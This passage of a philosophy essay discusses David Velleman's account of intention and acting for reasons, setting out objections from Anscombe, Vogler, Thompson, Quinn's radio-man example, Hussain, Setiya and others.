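Suppose a shopper picks up margarine by mistake, but it is cheaper and he likes to save money. When he finds it in his basket, he can tell himself that he is buying it because it is cheaper. This might be a real change of mind, in which case he now has a reason to keep it, or it might be an excuse for his mistake. Velleman can distinguish the two by asking whether the new thought guides what the shopper does next. Either way, picking up the margarine was still a mistake, and Velleman can say that it went against the expectation that should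 have guided it. An Anscombean will still object that this shopper is like a detective who takes notes on his own shopping and arranges for them to come true.

Velleman begins with a mental state that a person can have whether or not she goes on to act, and then adds what action requires. Some philosophers reject this starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they begin with successful action and treat merely intending as a defective form of it, much as some philosophers treat mere belief as defective knowledge. They then have to explain how intending, which seems to be a state, can be a form of acting, which is a process.

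### The order of means and ends

Candace Vogler and Michael Thompson develop another of Anscombe's ideas, that a person can set out the structure of an action by answering the question "Why?". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a cook chops hazelnuts, slices persimmons, adds watercress and tosses everything in a dressing. For Vogler, each step is rational because it leads towards the finished salad. Chopping more nuts after the salad is done isn't a step towards it.

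Vogler thinks philosophers should study practical reasoning the way logicians study arguments, by looking at the structure of actions instead of the mental states that lead to them. A logician can ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises without knowing what went on in anyone's head.

Thompson starts from how people explain their actions. A cook who is asked why he is chopping nuts may say "I'm making a salad", which explains the chopping as part of a larger action. He could also say "I want to make a salad", which seems to mention a desire. Thompson imagines people who give only the first kind of explanation. A cook among them who was still chopping would have to say both that he was dressing the salad, because that is part of making it, and that he wasn't, because he hadn't reached that step. To avoid this contradiction, they might start to say "I'm going to dress it" or "I intend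 to". Thompson concludes that such phrases show how far an action has progressed, and don't name a mental state that causes it.

If Thompson is right, there is no separate state of intending for Velleman to identify with a belief. But the story shows only that people *could* have come to talk about intentions without naming a mental state. The encyclopedia's entry on intention gives several cases that are hard to describe without referring to such a state. A man who intends to walk home by the shortest route takes a wrong turn, so he can no longer do what he intends. It is hard to say what makes the shortest route his aim, except that he has it in mind. Someone who intends to blink at three o'clock tomorrow has nothing to do until then. And a diner who intends to have either a drink or a dessert, but not both, isn't yet on her way to having either.

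Means and ends also occur where nobody acts on purpose. A spider builds its web thread by thread, and the earlier threads support the later ones. Vogler and Thompson can exclude the spider because they use Anscombe's question "Why?" to pick out actions, and the spider can't answer it. But if the cook's own grasp of the steps matters, we can ask how that grasp comes to organise what he does, and Velleman's expectation is one possible answer. Vogler could accept this answer, just as a logician can accept a psychologist's explanation of how people reason. Thompson would find it harder to accept, because it relies on the kind of state he denies.

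### Quinn's radio man

Warren Quinn (1993) imagined being in a strange functional state that disposed him to turn on a radio whenever he saw that it was off. He wouldn't be doing it to hear music, the news or anything else. Quinn thought this state might explain why he turned on a radio but would give him no reason to, not even a weak one.

The radio man example targets the view that a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to produce behaviour. On that view, he wants to turn on radios. Smithies and Weiss point out that he isn't acting by reflex, since he will go into a room because he believes there is a radio in it, but not if he believes the radio will explode. They therefore count his action as intentional but say he lacks a reason for it. If they are right, the example doesn't show that functional accounts leave out what makes an act intentional. Anscombe also allowed that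 people do things intentionally for no particular reason.

The radio man is less of a problem for Velleman's account than for the simple view of desire. The man can't say why he is turning on the radio, so on Velleman's view he has no reason to do it, and the inhibiting mechanism should hold him back.

But suppose Quinn's man watches himself for a week, learns that he turns on radios, and can now say, "I'm turning it on because that's what I do." In *Symposium on How We Get Along* (Clark, Schapiro and colleagues, 2014), Clark explains that, for Velleman, behaviour makes sense if we can understand it as resulting from a person's motives, habits and other characteristics. By this test, the man's habit seems to give him a reason. Velleman accepts "I'm punctual" as a justification for arriving on time, so he needs to explain why "I turn on radios" is worse. He could reply that being punctual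 fits with other things about a person, such as not liking to keep people waiting, while the radio habit fits with nothing and so explains very little. But the man would still have a weak reason, and Quinn said he had none.

Smithies and Weiss argue that a desire gives someone a reason only because it disposes her to feel attracted to something or averse to being without it, and that the radio man has neither feeling. They deny that these feelings are just causal roles, because they think we can imagine a man whose feeling of attraction to pleasure makes him avoid it. A functionalist might doubt that this man really feels attracted to pleasure.

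They also argue that a person has a reason only if she could rationally come to believe that she has it by reflection alone. The radio man has to watch himself to learn of his disposition, and even then, they say, a disposition to do something doesn't by itself count in favour of doing it. That last claim seems right, but it doesn't show that he needs a feeling. He might instead need to believe that having the radio on is good in some way.

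### Explaining an act and justifying it

The drive to understand raises the same question, because it too disposes a person to behave in a certain way. If a disposition to turn on radios doesn't justify turning them on, why should a disposition to do what makes sense justify doing it?

Hussain's main objection to Velleman is close to this. Suppose a man is short-tempered, has slept badly, and is about to shout at his son. He can see that his temper and tiredness would explain the shouting and still wonder whether they are any reason to shout. Seeing that something would explain an act seems different from seeing that it justifies the act.

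Hussain considers several ways of closing this gap. Velleman could say that a consideration is a reason *because* it explains, as an act might be wrong because it is cruel. But a person could then see that it explains without seeing that it is a reason, so Velleman would still have to explain how the person sees that it is a reason. He could say instead that being a reason simply *is* being explanatory in this way. But then the short-tempered man's question would be empty, and it seems to be a real one. This is a version of the open question argument. A third possibility is that to call something a reason is to express an attitude towards it. Velleman would then need to add this attitude to his account and say how it interacts with the drive to understand.

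Velleman replied that whether to do what makes sense isn't an open question for anyone who is deciding, since deciding just is trying to do what makes sense. But the short-tempered man is deciding what to do, and noticing how well his temper explains shouting doesn't seem to have settled his question. Velleman could say that the man is looking for something that would make even more sense, such as going for a walk. That may be so, but the man would probably say he is looking for something better to do.

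Setiya draws a different conclusion from the same gap. In *Explaining action* (2003), he argues that someone who acts for a reason takes it to explain what she is doing, but need not think it justifies her action. He therefore agrees with much of Velleman's description of acting for a reason. But Clark reports that Setiya thinks Velleman is wrong about the aim of action, and so rejects Velleman's theory of what people have reason to do. *Two kinds of purposive action* has a stricter account than Setiya's, on which someone who acts for reasons is aware of them *as* reasons, and this awareness is part of what makes her act. It holds that in unreflective behaviour, nature has made what the agent does sensible, and she cares only about the outcome.

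Schapiro gives an example that supports Hussain. Velleman compares an agent to an actor improvising a part, who has to behave in a way that makes sense. Schapiro points out that people watching bad acting usually understand what the actors are doing, but are disappointed because the actors haven't drawn them into the play. Velleman could answer that the *character's* behaviour doesn't make sense, even if the actor's does. That is true of some bad performances, but an actor can also be dull while playing a character whose behaviour makes sense.

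In 2004 Velleman conceded that people needn't approve of the drive to understand just because they can't step back from it. So he borrowed Shah's idea and suggested that people adopt doing what makes sense as a standard. He explained that they would do this because people who consciously follow a standard can use it to explain their own behaviour, which gives them a further motive to keep following it. The drive to understand therefore leads people to endorse the drive itself.

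But this would work for bad standards too. Suppose a man who tends to bear grudges adopts the rule "never forgive". The rule will make his behaviour easier for him to understand and give him a further motive to continue it, but that doesn't make it a good rule. Velleman has explained how people might come to treat intelligibility as an authority, but he hasn't shown that they are right to do so.

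Velleman also hoped that, because everyone who acts has the drive, it would allow for reasons that hold for everyone. Clark doubts that his theory supports this. Everyone who searches for something wants to find it, but one person is looking for her keys and another for his dog, and there may be nothing they both want to find. Similarly, each person may try to make sense of each thing she does without having any general desire to make sense of herself. Clark suggests that Velleman could instead claim that human beings happen to share such a desire, but this would be a claim about human nature, not about what it is to act.

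### Adding detail or starting again

A functional account could meet some of these objections by including more. To deal with deviant causes, it would need a better description of how an expectation guides movement. To accommodate Vogler's view, it would need expectations that cover a whole series of steps and how each contributes to the end. To answer Quinn, it could include feelings of attraction or beliefs about what is good, as long as these can also be defined by what they do. Smithies and Weiss would say that the feelings can't be defined that way.

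A functionalist can answer only part of Hussain's objection. They could describe a system that treats some considerations as justifying what it does, holds itself to standards and criticises itself when it falls short. This would explain what it is to be moved by something *as* a reason, but it wouldn't show that the standards are correct. If Setiya is right about acting for a reason, an account of action doesn't have to show that, though Velleman wanted his to.

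More detail won't satisfy Anscombe or Thompson, because they object to explaining an action by a separate mental state that causes it. One traditional argument on their side is that reasons and actions are too closely connected for one to cause the other. Wanting tea partly consists in being inclined to make some, so wanting tea and making it don't seem to be linked by a law scientists could discover. *Functional Explanations* (2014) answers this kind of argument by considering the covering-law model, on which one explains an event by deriving it from a general law and the circumstances. It argues that if this model doesn't fit explanations of action, then for the same reasons it doesn't fit explanations in natural science that mention things defined by their functions. The heart is a simple example, since pumping blood is part of what makes something a heart. If the argument is right, a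 close connection between reasons and actions doesn't show that explaining actions is different in kind from explaining how the body works.

Anscombe could accept this and still distinguish intentional action from the pumping of a heart. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone knows that it does, but on her view a woman can't be making tea intentionally unless she knows that she is. Velleman tries to capture this by making the woman's knowledge one of the causes of what she does. Anscombe would say that this again treats the knowledge as something separate from the action.

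Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what raising one's arm involves beyond the arm going up. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention separates two projects that are easy to confuse. The more ambitious one is to answer Wittgenstein by explaining action in terms of events that nobody performs. Velleman attempts this when he looks for the agent among the workings of the mind. The more modest one is to assume that people do things, such as raising their arms, and to explain what makes some of these things intentional. Someone who thinks the ambitious project is hopeless could still attempt the modest one and hold that the woman in the café decides on the salad by coming to believe that she will have it.
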